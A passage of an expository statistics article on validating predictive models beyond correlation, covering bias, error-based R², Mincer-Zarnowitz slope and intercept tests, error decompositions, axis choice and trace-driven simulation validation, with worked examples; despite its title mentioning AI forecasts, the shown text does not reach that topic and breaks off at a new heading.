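# Validating predictive models beyond correlation: slope, intercept and bias tests, and what they show about forecasts of AI capability and risk

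## What does a high correlation between predictions and outcomes show?

A predictive model is any procedure that uses information available now to estimate something nobody has yet measured, such as tomorrow's rainfall, the fat on a steer at slaughter, the course of a patient's illness, or the score of a future AI system on a test. Researchers validate a model by comparing its predictions with what then happened. Each prediction and the outcome later measured for the same case form a predicted-observed pair. Researchers in many fields summarize a set of these pairs with the correlation coefficient, r, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely the pairs lie along a straight line. An r near 1 means that they lie close to a rising line, but r does not measure whether that line is the one on which predictions equal outcomes.

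On a graph with predictions on the horizontal axis and outcomes on the vertical axis, accurate predictions lie on the identity line, where outcomes equal predictions. The five invented pairs below lie close to a different line.

| Predicted | Observed | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 | 16 |
| 20 | 29 | 9 |
| 30 | 35 | 5 |
| 40 | 41 | 1 |
| 50 | 44 | −6 |

The correlation here is r = 0.99 (calculated for this report, like every figure derived from these pairs). The model puts the five cases in the right order, but its prediction is 16 too low for the lowest case and 6 too high for the highest. A user who relied on these predictions and needed to act whenever the outcome passed 25 would have wrongly done nothing in the first two cases.

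### Measures of error and of association

Let $p_i$ be the prediction and $o_i$ the outcome for case $i$, with $n$ cases in all and averages $\bar p$ and $\bar o$. Bias is the average of observed minus predicted:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (o_i - p_i)$$

A positive bias means that the model predicts too low. In the five pairs it is 5. Errors of opposite sign cancel, so a model can have no bias and still miss every case badly. The root mean squared error avoids this because it is the square root of the average squared error. For the five pairs, the squared errors add up to 399, their average is 79.8 and the square root of that is 8.9. Both measures are in the units of the outcome, so a user can compare them with the size of error that would matter in practice.

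The formula for r has a different structure:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(o_i-\bar o)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2\,\sum_i (o_i-\bar o)^2}}$$

The formula for the correlation coefficient, r, does not include the difference between each prediction and its outcome. In *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data*, Li (2017) identifies this as the flaw in using r to measure accuracy, because r depends on how far the points lie from a fitted line, whereas accuracy depends on how far predictions lie from outcomes.

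The consequence takes two lines of algebra. Suppose someone changes every prediction from $p_i$ to $a + bp_i$, with $b$ positive. The average prediction becomes $a + b\bar p$, and each deviation from the average becomes

$$(a + bp_i) - (a + b\bar p) = b(p_i - \bar p).$$

The constant $a$ drops out. The numerator gains a factor of $b$, and the denominator gains the square root of $b^2$, which is $|b|$. These cancel if $b$ is positive, so adding 1,000 to every prediction or dividing every prediction by 50 leaves r unchanged. If $b$ is negative, only the sign of r changes.

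Two different quantities go by the name R², which makes published figures harder to read. One is the squared correlation, r². The other is one minus squared error over variance, or the error-based R² for short:

$$\text{error-based } R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - p_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar o)^2}$$

The error-based R² equals 1 when every prediction is exact and 0 when the model does no better than predicting the average outcome for every case. It is negative when the model does worse than that. The error-based R² and r² are equal when the predictions come from a least-squares fit (the one with the smallest summed squared error) that includes an intercept, and are compared with the same outcomes used for the fit. Otherwise they can differ widely. In the five pairs, r² is 0.98 and the error-based R² is 1 − 399/234, or −0.71, so a report could legitimately give either number as the model's "R²".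 Tarald Kvålseth classified eight existing formulas for R² in 1985, according to *The Pitfalls of R-squared*, the guide to kvr2, a teaching package for statisticians.

For the five pairs, the model also does worse than a constant prediction of 30, which is the average of its own predictions. Predicting 30 every time would have given a summed squared error of 359, against the model's 399. This comparison avoids the objection that the average outcome is an unfair benchmark because nobody knows it until the outcomes are in. The model's predictions differed between cases in the right direction, but those differences increased its total error.

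The error-based R² is sometimes negative in practice too. Li cites a survey of 296 applications of predictive models in which it ranged from −1.53 to 0.97. In Li's own simulations, r stayed at exactly 1 while the predictions got steadily worse. When every prediction was 90% of the true value, the error-based R² was 0.96; at 60% it was 0.33, and at 30% it was −1.06. The loss was smaller when Li shrank the predictions towards the average outcome instead of towards zero, and at 30% of the true spread the error-based R² was still 0.51. Predictions that vary too little but have the right centre lose accuracy, but they are still better than predicting the average outcome every time. Predictions that vary too much, like those in the five pairs, can be worse than that.

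Predictions that span too narrow a range are a problem in medicine. *Current Status and Future Opportunities in Modeling Clinical Characteristics of Multiple Sclerosis* describes a model whose predictions run only from 4 to 6 on a disability scale where patients' actual scores run from 0 to 10. If the predicted and actual scores form a perfectly straight, upward-sloping line, the correlation (r) is still 1. Models that miss the scale in this way are "quite common", according to the review.

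McPhee and Walmsley (2017), in *Misuse of coefficient of determination for empirical validation of models*, illustrated the point with real measurements. They took the BeefSpecs model's predictions of fat depth for 80 steers and scored them against three sets of outcomes: the true outcomes, the same outcomes with 3 mm added to each, and the outcomes flipped about their average, so that the fattest animals became the leanest.

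| Outcomes used | Bias (mm) | Root mean squared error (mm) | r² | Error-based R² | Predictions within 1.5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.06 | 1.72 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 65% |
| 3 mm added | 3.06 | 3.51 | 0.43 | −1.55 | 14% |
| Flipped | 0.06 | 3.68 | 0.43 | −1.80 | 31% |

Ultrasound scanners must meet the 1.5 mm tolerance to be accredited in the national beef genetic improvement scheme. r² alone does not distinguish the three rows. In the last row, r is negative because the model ranks the animals in reverse order, but squaring removes the sign. Bias does not reveal the reversal either, since it is as small in that row as in the first.

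### A wide range of cases raises r

In one of Li's simulations, which added random noise to the predictions, r rose from 0.970 to 0.979 as the predictions went from correctly scaled to 20% too large, while the error-based R² fell from 0.93 to 0.75. The correlation rose because r depends on the spread along the line relative to the scatter around it, and the predictions had spread out while the noise stayed the same size. Anything else that widens the spread without adding scatter will also raise r, such as choosing more varied cases.

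Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, gave the standard demonstration that r can be high without close agreement. They measured how fast 17 people could breathe out, once with a full-sized flow meter and once with a miniature one. (Neither meter gives the certain truth, but r is calculated the same way for predictions and outcomes.) The correlation was 0.94 across all 17 people, 0.88 among those below 500 litres a minute and 0.90 among those above. If r measured agreement, the meters would agree less well in each subgroup than in the whole group, which Bland and Altman call absurd. They had picked colleagues and relatives to cover a wide range of flow rates, which raised r. The two meters differed by as much as 80 litres a minute on the same person, far too much for clinical use.

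A more varied set of cases raises r even when the errors stay the same size. Suppose each outcome equals its prediction plus a random error with a standard deviation of 10. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 10, r is 0.71. If they have a standard deviation of 30, r is 0.95 (own arithmetic). The root mean squared error is 10 in both cases. The error-based R² also rises, from 0.5 to 0.9. Li and McPhee and Walmsley recommend versions of it in place of r², and it does respond to errors of level and scale, but a high value can still be due largely to a varied set of cases. Someone who will use a model only on patients in the middle of the range needs the error for those patients, in the units of the outcome.

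Testing the correlation for statistical significance adds little. The test shows whether a correlation this large would be surprising if the two quantities were unrelated, but Bland and Altman point out that it would be amazing if two methods designed to measure the same thing were unrelated. The same is true of a model's predictions and the outcomes it was built to predict.

### Shared trends raise it further

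When the pairs follow one another in time, the significance test can fail. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, Yule (1926) compared the proportion of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and r was 0.95. By the ordinary test, the odds against a chance result of this size were many millions to one, but Yule thought the correlation was meaningless.

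A common explanation was that time, or the progress of science, had driven both series down. Yule found this unsatisfying and looked for the fault in the test, which assumes that each year's value is independent of the one before. A proportion that falls for years on end breaks that assumption. To see how much this matters, he took two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Over a full cycle, their correlation is zero. Over a short stretch, each wave is nearly a straight line, rising or falling, so the correlation is usually close to +1 or −1, and values near the true figure of zero are the least common. Yule suggested that some historical records behave like these short stretches, since 46 years can be a very small sample of a slow process.

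Half a century later economists were still publishing regressions with this defect. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. With 50 values in each series, the usual test at the 5% level gave a significant result about three-quarters of the time, when it should have done so one time in twenty. The average R², corrected for the number of explanatory series, was 0.26 with one unrelated series as the explanation and 0.59 with five. When Granger and Newbold used the step-to-step changes instead of the levels, the average R² dropped to about zero. They also cite a regression of British consumption on other spending and the money stock for 1947 to 1962, in which the corrected R² was 0.99 for the levels and −0.03 for the changes. Granger (2018), in *Spurious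 Regressions*, says more generally that the danger arises whenever each series is highly autocorrelated, which means that its neighbouring values lie close together.

A forecast of anything that grows can correlate highly with the outcome even when it gets the growth rate wrong. If an outcome rises by the same amount every year for ten years, a forecast of any other constant yearly rise will correlate with it at exactly 1, even if the forecast growth is five times too fast. Comparing predicted changes with observed changes removes the shared trend, and Granger and Newbold recommend this for such series, though not as a universal remedy. They also note that a naive baseline of "no change", which needs no model, often does adequately on economic data. A model whose predictions stay close to the level of a slow-moving series may therefore be no better than that baseline.

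### Performance on new cases

What a high correlation shows also depends on which data the predictions and outcomes come from. In-sample performance is a model's fit to the data used to build it, while out-of-sample performance is its accuracy on other cases. Li uses the term "predictive accuracy" only for out-of-sample performance. *The pursuit of accurate predictive models of the bioactivity of small molecules* describes the standard practice in chemistry, which is to split the data before modelling and keep at least one part for testing.

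The in-sample figure is flattering because the fitting procedure adapts the model to the accidents of the sample along with any real pattern. Take 100 cases and ten predictors that have no connection with the outcome. Least squares will still find coefficients that give an in-sample R² of about 0.10 on average (own arithmetic). Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, derives what to expect when the modeller instead leaves out one case, fits the model to the rest, predicts the missing case and repeats this for all of them:

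$$E[R^2_{\text{out}}] \approx \frac{n\psi - 1}{n-1}, \qquad \psi = \rho^2 - \frac{(1-\rho^2)(k+1)}{(n-k-1)\,D^*}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cases, $k$ the number of predictors and $\rho^2$ the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors explain in the whole population. The factor $D^*$ is 1 when all cases have equal leverage on the fit, and lower when a few cases lie far from the rest. The expected value for the ten useless predictors is about −0.13 when $D^*$ is 1. Predictors that are related to the outcome can still be too weak to help. With 100 cases and ten predictors, the predictors must explain about 12% of the variance for the model's expected accuracy on a new case to match that of the plain average. They must explain about 15% if $D^*$ is 0.75, roughly Tipton's average for skewed predictors (own arithmetic from Tipton's formulas).

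Tipton also shows that r² equals the error-based R² in sample but not out of sample, so a model's predictions can correlate positively with new outcomes and still be less accurate than the average of those outcomes. Her example is a published study by Stachl and colleagues, who predicted the personality of 624 people from 1,821 measures of smartphone behaviour and reported out-of-sample correlations of 0.20 to 0.40. Her formulas gave no reason to expect least squares to beat the sample mean on those data, but ridge regression, which pulls the coefficients towards zero, might have done so. An out-of-sample figure is also only an estimate, and the usual margins of error for the in-sample R² do not hold when predictors outnumber cases. *The out-of-sample $R^2$* (2023) gives a standard error for the out-of-sample figure.

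Testing on new cases does not change how r is calculated, however, so r can still be high when the predictions are far off. If the five pairs at the start were all new cases, r would still be 0.99 and the predictions would be just as far off.

### Uses of r

Some decisions depend only on how cases rank. For example, an inspector who can visit only two of five sites wants the two worst, and the model in the five-pair example would pick them correctly despite its errors of level and scale. A high r is reasonable evidence that a model can be used this way, provided that r was calculated over the same range of cases the inspector will face. A rank correlation is a more direct measure because it uses only the order of the values, whereas r also falls when the relationship is curved, even if the order is perfect.

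Correlation can also be used as a diagnostic, and Li mentions an earlier proposal to treat r as a measure of "potential skill". The best straight-line correction to a set of predictions leaves a summed squared error equal to $(1-r^2)$ times the summed squared deviations of the outcomes from their average, so r² is the highest error-based R² that such a correction can reach. For the five pairs, regressing observed on predicted values gives a correction that would cut the summed squared error from 399 to 3.6. That figure is in-sample, since the same five pairs are used to fit and score the correction. The gain will carry over to new predictions only if the model's errors keep following the same pattern.

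## How do slope, intercept and bias tests work?

To find out which straight line the predicted-observed pairs lie close to, a researcher can fit it and compare it with the identity line. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, did this for business forecasts of the American economy, and economists have used their regression of outcomes on predictions as a standard check ever since:

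$$o_i = a + b\,p_i + e_i$$

The intercept $a$ is the outcome that the line gives when the prediction is zero. The slope $b$ is the average rise in the outcome when the prediction rises by one unit, and $e_i$ is the part of each outcome that the line misses. Least squares gives

$$b = \frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(o_i-\bar o)}{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}, \qquad a = \bar o - b\,\bar p$$

When the intercept $a$ is 0 and the slope $b$ is 1, the fitted line is the identity line, and a user can use each prediction without adjusting it. The five invented pairs have a slope of 480/1000 = 0.48 and an intercept of 35 − 0.48 × 30 = 20.6. When the prediction rose by 10, the outcome rose by only 4.8 on average.

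### What each departure means

A slope between zero and one means that the predictions are too spread out, because the differences between them are larger than the differences in outcome that follow. In the five pairs, the fitted line minus the prediction is 20.6 − 0.52 × the prediction, which is zero when the prediction is about 39.6. The model therefore predicts too low below that point and too high above it.

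A slope above one means that the predictions span too narrow a range. The multiple sclerosis model's predictions span 2 points, while patients' scores span 10, so its slope would be 5 if predictions and scores fell on a perfect line (own arithmetic). A slope of zero means that the predictions are no more useful than the average outcome. A negative slope means that the model ranks cases in the wrong order.

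If the slope is one but the average error is not zero, the fitted line is parallel to the identity line. Every prediction is then off by the same amount on average, and adding a constant to all of them removes the bias.

The slope can be below one even when the predictions vary no more than the outcomes do. It equals $r\,s_o/s_p$, where $r$ is the correlation and $s_o$ and $s_p$ are the standard deviations of the outcomes and the predictions, so it falls when the predictions track the outcomes less closely, even if their spread stays the same. *Common Verification Methods*, a guide to checking weather forecasts, shows this with 575 forecasts of wind at an ocean buoy. The correlation with the measured wind was 0.789 for forecasts of current conditions and 0.595 for forecasts 36 hours ahead, and the fitted line was flatter for the later ones. With an unchanged spread, that fall in $r$ would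 lower the slope by a quarter (own arithmetic).

The slope is one when the standard deviation of the predictions equals $r\,s_o$. A forecaster whose predictions correlate at 0.6 with the outcomes should therefore let them vary only 60% as much as the outcomes. Mincer and Zarnowitz call a forecast efficient when its errors are uncorrelated with the forecast values, which is the same condition as a slope of one. If the errors did correlate with the forecasts, the forecaster could have reduced them using only the forecasts.

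### Why the intercept is not the bias

Taking the average of both sides of the regression gives

$$\text{bias} = \bar o - \bar p = a - (1-b)\,\bar p$$

The intercept and the bias are therefore equal only if the slope is one or the average prediction is zero. In the five pairs, the intercept is 20.6, but the bias is 20.6 − 0.52 × 30 = 5. Adding 5 to every prediction would remove the bias but leave an intercept of 18.2.

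Conversely, if every outcome is 90% of its prediction, the intercept is zero although every positive prediction is too high. The intercept also depends on where zero is on the measurement scale. For example, a temperature forecast with a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of 0 in degrees Celsius has an intercept of 3.2 in degrees Fahrenheit, while its slope is still 0.9 (own arithmetic). In many applications no prediction is near zero, so the intercept is an extrapolation far outside the data.

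Holden and Peel (1990), in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts*, point out that an intercept of zero and a slope of one are sufficient but not necessary for a forecast to be unbiased. A forecaster can therefore fail the test and still be right on average.

### Testing the slope and the line

Even an ideal forecaster will get a slope slightly different from one in a finite sample, so a researcher needs to know how large a difference chance could produce. Let SSE₁ be the summed squared error that remains after fitting the line. The test statistic for the slope is

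$$t = \frac{b-1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\text{SSE}_1/(n-2)}{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}}}$$

The denominator is the standard error of the slope. It shrinks when the pairs lie closer to the line, when there are more of them, and when the predictions cover a wider range. For the five pairs, SSE₁ is 3.6, the standard error is 0.035 and t is −15.0. With three degrees of freedom (five pairs minus two fitted coefficients), a t value beyond ±3.18 is significant at the 5% level.

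A separate test of the intercept adds confusion, because the two estimates move together. The fitted line always passes through the point where both variables have their averages, so if the predictions are positive, a flatter line must meet the vertical axis higher up. A joint test avoids this by comparing the whole fitted line with the identity line:

$$F = \frac{(\text{SSE}_0 - \text{SSE}_1)/2}{\text{SSE}_1/(n-2)}$$

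SSE₀ is the summed squared error of the raw predictions. The numerator is the reduction in squared error from fitting the line, divided by two, the number of fitted coefficients. The denominator is the remaining squared error per degree of freedom. If the true line is the identity line, F should be near 1. For the five pairs, F is (395.4/2)/(3.6/3), or about 165, which exceeds the 5% critical value of 9.55.

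A simpler test for bias divides the average error by its standard error. For the five pairs, the average error is 5 and its standard error is 3.7, so t is 1.35, well short of the critical value of 2.78 (own arithmetic). The model would therefore pass if it were tested only for bias. Its wrong slope makes the errors range from +16 to −6, which inflates the standard error so much that a bias of 5 looks like chance. Mincer and Zarnowitz recommend running the joint test first and, if it rejects, testing the average error and the slope separately. All these critical values assume that the errors are independent and equally spread out at every predicted value.

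The results can differ greatly between variables that the same people forecast. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) applied the joint test to quarterly surveys of forecasters, which the National Bureau of Economic Research and the American Statistical Association had run since 1968. The inflation forecasts did very badly and tended strongly to be too low, while the forecasts of several other variables did much better.

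### Splitting the squared error into three parts

A significant F shows that something is wrong with the line but not how much it matters. To measure that, researchers can divide the mean squared error into parts, a method that McPhee and Walmsley trace to the economist Henri Theil (1966).

The derivation starts from the error of a single prediction, which is $o_i - p_i = a - (1-b)p_i + e_i$. The mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors about that average. The constant $a$ contributes nothing to the variance, and least squares makes $e_i$ uncorrelated with $p_i$, so the variance is the sum of two terms:

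$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + (1-b)^2 s_p^2 + (1-r^2)\,s_o^2$$

The variances here use $n$ as the divisor. The first term comes from the average error, the second comes from the wrong slope, and the third is the scatter around the fitted line. The sum of the first two is the systematic error, which a straight-line correction would remove. For the five pairs, the equation is 79.8 = 25 + 54.1 + 0.7, so about 99% of the squared error is systematic, and more than two-thirds of the squared error comes from the slope.

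Mincer and Zarnowitz published this breakdown for forecasts made by groups of business economists, companies, banks and magazines. Four of the forecasts of yearly levels, covering 1953 to 1963 (to 1962 for plant and equipment), show how much the causes of error can differ. Amounts are in billions of dollars, except for industrial production, which is in index points.

| Forecast | r² | Intercept | Slope | Bias | Share of squared error from bias | From slope | From scatter | F |
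|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption, set E | 0.995 | 28.8 | 0.931 | 8.8 | 76% | 12% | 12% | 34 |
| Gross national product, set G | 0.995 | 32.5 | 0.925 | −1.8 | 5% | 55% | 41% | 6.6 |
| Plant and equipment, set E | 0.667 | 13.3 | 0.605 | 0.6 | 4% | 44% | 52% | 3.7 |
| Industrial production, set F | 0.952 | 4.0 | 0.968 | −0.8 | 3% | 2% | 95% | 0.2 |

The F values are this report's own calculations from the rounded shares, using the formula $(n-2)/2$ times the ratio of systematic error to scatter. For the consumption forecast, this gives 34, while Mincer and Zarnowitz report 40. They tested at the 10% level, where the critical value is about 3. The plant and equipment forecast would pass at the 5% level.

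The two forecasts with an r² of 0.995 both fail, while the industrial production forecast passes with an r² of 0.952. The two that fail need different corrections. The consumption forecasts were mostly too low and needed to be raised. The gross national product forecasts were nearly right on average but varied too much from year to year. Their intercept is the larger one, and it is positive even though the average forecast was slightly too high.

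Across the whole set, Mincer and Zarnowitz found that scatter was usually the largest component of the squared error, and that bias often made up as much as a quarter of it. The slopes were consistently below one, but mostly only slightly.

### Levels and changes give different slopes

The same forecasts do worse when the test compares predicted changes with observed changes. For consumption in set E, r² falls from 0.995 to 0.44 and the slope from 0.93 to 0.50. For gross national product in set G, the slope falls from 0.93 to 0.77. Some fall in r² is expected because taking changes removes the shared trend, but the fall in the slope needs another explanation.

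If last year's value is known exactly, forecasts of the level and of the change have the same error, because the same number is subtracted from both the outcome and the prediction. The bias and mean squared error are therefore also the same, and only the split of the mean squared error between slope and scatter can differ. A slope of one for levels requires errors that are uncorrelated with the predicted level. For changes, Mincer and Zarnowitz show that an efficient forecast must also have errors uncorrelated with last year's value. A forecaster who meets this second condition has already used what last year's value could add to the forecast.

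In practice, forecasters work from a preliminary figure for last year, and errors in that figure pull the slope for changes downward. This explains part of the fall, so a slope of 0.5 for changes is weaker evidence against a forecaster than it looks.

Forecasters also have a reputation for predicting changes that are too small, but this is not necessarily a fault. Efficient forecasts of change vary less than the actual changes, because the variance of the actual changes equals the variance of the predicted changes plus the variance of the errors. The forecasters Mincer and Zarnowitz studied underestimated changes in several series, but largely because they underestimated growth in rising series.

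### Murphy's two decompositions

In 1988 the meteorologist Allan Murphy rearranged the same three terms into a formula for skill, measured by the error-based R²:

$$\text{error-based } R^2 = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{s_p}{s_o}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\text{bias}}{s_o}\right)^2$$

The second term is zero when the predictions have the right spread, $r\,s_o$, and the third is zero when the average error is zero. For the five pairs, the equation gives 0.98 − 1.16 − 0.53 = −0.71, subtracting 1.16 for wrong scale and 0.53 for wrong level.

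Murphy had published a more general split in 1973, which meteorologists have used for many years. It has three terms:

$$\text{MSE} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Uncertainty is the variance of the outcomes, which no forecaster controls. Discrimination measures how far the average outcome differs between cases with different predictions. Miscalibration is the average squared distance between the original predictions and the recalibrated ones. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes* (2026) uses this measure to separate miscalibration from the information in a forecast. If the researcher recalibrates with a straight line, the five pairs give 79.8 = 79.1 − 46.1 + 46.8 (own arithmetic).

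*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) shows that when forecasts are recalibrated with a straight line, Mincer and Zarnowitz's bias and slope terms add up to the miscalibration, and their scatter term equals uncertainty minus discrimination. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) proves a version of the decomposition for a wider family of error measures that includes squared error.

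Discrimination is assessed separately from calibration because a well-calibrated model may still be unable to tell high outcomes from low ones. A forecaster who always predicts the long-run average, for example, has no miscalibration but also no discrimination. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2022) compares two models of the size of a butterfly population, a null model with no explanatory variables and a ridge regression. Both were well calibrated, but the ridge regression was considerably better at telling large populations from small ones.

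Gneiting and Resin also recalibrate without a straight line. They use isotonic regression, which fits the best curve that never falls as the prediction rises. This detects curved miscalibration that a line can miss, for instance when a model is accurate for low and high predictions but too low in the middle. Because the method is more flexible than a line, it needs more data. For example, the outcomes in the five pairs already rise with the predictions, so isotonic regression would fit all five exactly and leave no scatter.

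### Recalibration

Someone who has estimated the line can use it to correct the next prediction:

$$p_{\text{new, corrected}} = a + b\,p_{\text{new}}$$

Mincer and Zarnowitz describe this correction as two steps, first shifting all predictions by the bias and then rotating them around their average until the slope is one. For the five pairs, the shift reduces the mean squared error from 79.8 to 54.8, and the rotation reduces it to 0.7. After both steps, the predictions of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 become 25.4, 30.2, 35, 39.8 and 44.6.

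Correcting a forecast can change whether it beats a benchmark. Mincer and Zarnowitz compared each set of forecasts with an extrapolation from past values of the same series. The mean squared error of the set E consumption forecasts was 2.9 times that of the extrapolation, so a user would have done better with the extrapolation. After each was given its own straight-line correction, the ratio fell to 0.375. The forecasts contained useful information about consumption that the extrapolation lacked, but their level was wrong.

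These gains are measured on the same data used to fit the line. With 20 pairs from an ideal forecaster, the line's adjustments only fit noise, so they will lower the mean squared error by about 10% on average on those pairs and raise it by about 10% on new cases like them (own arithmetic).

One can check the correction without extra data by leaving out each pair in turn, as Tipton does. For the five pairs, this gives a mean squared error of 2.1, three times the in-sample error of 0.7 (own arithmetic). The correction is still clearly worth making, since the raw predictions have an error of 79.8.

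Leaving out one case at a time cannot show whether the fault will persist. Mincer and Zarnowitz make their correction conditional on the process behind the outcomes and the forecasting method both staying basically unchanged. If the modeller has since repaired the model, the old correction makes the predictions worse. Suppose the next five predictions are again 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, but the true line is now the identity line. Applying the old correction would add 79.1 to the mean squared error, exactly as much as it removed before (own arithmetic). Of these checks, only a test on later cases, which were not used to estimate the correction, can reveal such a change.

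### Which variable goes on which axis

The tests above plot predictions on the horizontal axis and outcomes on the vertical one. Researchers in ecology and related fields have often done the reverse. *How to evaluate models* (Piñeiro, Perelman and colleagues, 2008) reviewed the literature and found no consensus on which to use. Swapping the axes changes the slope and intercept but not r², which is probably why some researchers thought the choice made no difference.

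Suppose a forecast is efficient and unbiased, so that each outcome is the prediction plus an error uncorrelated with it. The covariance between predictions and outcomes then equals the variance of the predictions. Dividing the covariance by the variance of the predictions gives the slope of observed on predicted, which is one. Dividing it by the variance of the outcomes gives the slope of predicted on observed:

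$$\frac{s_p^2}{s_o^2} = r^2$$

In any set of pairs, the two slopes multiply to r². For the five pairs, they are 0.48 and 2.05. An efficient forecast has a slope of 1 when outcomes are regressed on forecasts, so if its r² is 0.56, its slope on the reversed axes is also 0.56. Someone who compared that second slope with 1 would wrongly conclude that the forecaster was too timid.

Piñeiro and colleagues argue for putting observed values on the vertical axis, based partly on a simulation. Pauwels, Guyot and Walker (2019) describe and dispute that simulation in *Evaluating model results in scatter plots*. It added random noise with a standard deviation of 15 to the numbers from 1 to 60 to make "observations", then fitted a regression to produce "predictions". Regressing observed on predicted values gave a slope of one and an intercept of zero. Regressing predicted on observed values gave slopes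 that varied between 0.4 and 0.8 across runs, and Pauwels and colleagues derive the expected value of 0.56 without simulation.

Pauwels and colleagues have a point when they object that the set-up guaranteed the result. Least-squares predictions always have a slope of exactly one and an intercept of exactly zero when compared with the outcomes used to fit the model. The simulation therefore shows that the Mincer-Zarnowitz test is uninformative for in-sample predictions from such a fit and becomes informative only on new cases, but it shows nothing about models in general.

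Pauwels and colleagues base their second objection on a real example. They ran a poorly tuned rainfall model for the Zwalm, a river in Belgium, over the first four months of 1994. The model clearly underestimated the peak flows and tended to overestimate the low ones. The fitted line showed this pattern when measured flow was on the horizontal axis, but it lay close to the identity line when simulated flow was there instead. They concluded that putting simulated flow on the horizontal axis had made a bad model look good.

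The two lines describe different things, and both can be right. The line for observed on predicted gives the average flow that followed a given prediction, which is useful for deciding whether to close the floodgates. The reverse line gives the average prediction for flows that turned out to be a given size. An engineer reviewing past floods may want this, but predictions that fall short at the peaks do not by themselves show that the model is faulty, since every efficient forecast with an r² below one has this shortfall. To distinguish a model whose predictions vary too little from ordinary uncertainty, the engineer would have to compare the reverse slope with r², not with one. Pauwels and colleagues add that a scatter plot is usually not enough, whichever way the axes are chosen, and that bias, root mean squared error and correlation should accompany it.

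A slope of one on the reversed axes is the right target for one purpose, which is using predictions in place of outcomes nobody has measured. Lee and Chen (2026) consider studies that do this in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*. In research on brain ageing, for example, a model estimates a person's biological age, and researchers then test whether the estimate is related to a disease or a treatment. Least-squares predictions lie closer to the average than the true values do, by a factor of R². Any association with a third variable shrinks by the same factor, if that variable is related to the prediction only through the outcome. If a disease truly adds 2 years to biological age and R² is 0.6, the estimated effect will be 1.2 years (own arithmetic).

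Lee and Chen's method constrains the regression so that the slope of predicted on observed is one and the average prediction matches the average outcome. Under the same assumption, this recovers the full 2 years. But the predictions for individuals get worse. With an R² of 0.6, the method spreads them further from the average, which raises their mean squared error from 40% to 67% of the variance of the outcomes and lowers the slope of observed on predicted from one to 0.6 (own arithmetic). Ordinary regression is the better choice for a doctor who wants the best estimate for a single patient.

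## When do these tests mislead, and what can be used instead?

The regression tests assume that good predictions scatter around the identity line. *Validation of Trace-Driven Simulation Models* (Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Van Groenendaal, 1996) describes a kind of model for which this assumption is wrong. In a trace-driven simulation, analysts feed recorded inputs into a model in their historical order. For example, they might run a year of actual customer demand through a simulated warehouse and compare the simulated cost with the real one. If nobody recorded how long deliveries took, the simulation has to draw those times at random. Even if the distribution is right, the drawn times will not match the real ones, so simulated and real costs will differ by chance.

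Kleijnen and colleagues call such a simulation valid if its outputs have the same mean and variance as the real ones. The slope of the fitted line is $r\,s_o/s_p$, which equals $r$ when the variances are equal. If $r$ is 0.8 and the average cost is 100, a valid simulation has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 20, whichever variable goes on the horizontal axis (own arithmetic). With enough data, the F-test will reject this simulation even though it is valid.

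To find out how often this happens, Kleijnen and colleagues used a second simulation in place of the real warehouse, because with a real one nobody would know whether a rejection was correct. The two simulations shared ten years of daily demand but drew their delivery times separately. Over 500 repetitions, the usual test rejected valid simulations substantially more often than its nominal error rate implies. The companion paper, *Validation of Trace-Driven Simulation Models* (Kleijnen, Bettonvil and Groenendaal, 1998), repeated the exercise with queues and found that, within a certain range, a worse simulation was more likely to pass. The formula for the slope suggests one way this can happen. With simulated output on the vertical axis, as in that paper, the slope is $r\,s_p/s_o$. If the correlation $r$ is 0.8, a simulation whose standard deviation is 25% too large has a slope of exactly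 one (own arithmetic).

Their replacement test regresses the differences between real and simulated outputs on their sums. It works because

$$\text{cov}(o-p,\; o+p) = s_o^2 - s_p^2$$

so the slope is zero when the two variances are equal, and the intercept is then zero when the means are equal too. An F-test checks both at once. For the five invented pairs, the slope is −0.35 and F is about 90, so the model fails this test as well.

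The new test needs independent and roughly normal outputs, and the queueing results needed a logarithmic transformation first. Two unrelated series with the same mean and variance will pass the test. It would also reject an efficient forecast, which should vary less than the outcomes. Kleijnen and colleagues do not recommend it for predictions made from differing inputs, where each point has its own expected value.

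The right target for the slope depends on whether the model produces one possible outcome or the expected outcome. If it produces one possible outcome, analysts can average many simulation runs for each case to estimate the expected outcome, which makes a slope of one the right target again. This takes more computing time, and the averages no longer show whether single runs vary as much as real outcomes do.

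The same distinction helps to settle an older dispute in agricultural modelling. S. R. Harrison argued in 1990 that regression with a joint F-test was an unsound way to validate models of farming systems. Mayer, Stuart and Swain (1994), in *Regression of real-world data on model output*, replied with a larger set of simulated experiments, in which the test performed well except with some kinds of error. McPhee and Walmsley describe this test as one for deterministic models, whose output contains no random error. Mayer and colleagues can therefore be right about deterministic models while Kleijnen and colleagues are right about simulations with random output.

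The mistake is easy to make. Kleijnen himself recommended the old test in 1995, and the 1996 paper cites a researcher who found a slope below one and a positive intercept and tried to explain them away, although a valid simulation would give those results.

### Too few cases and too many

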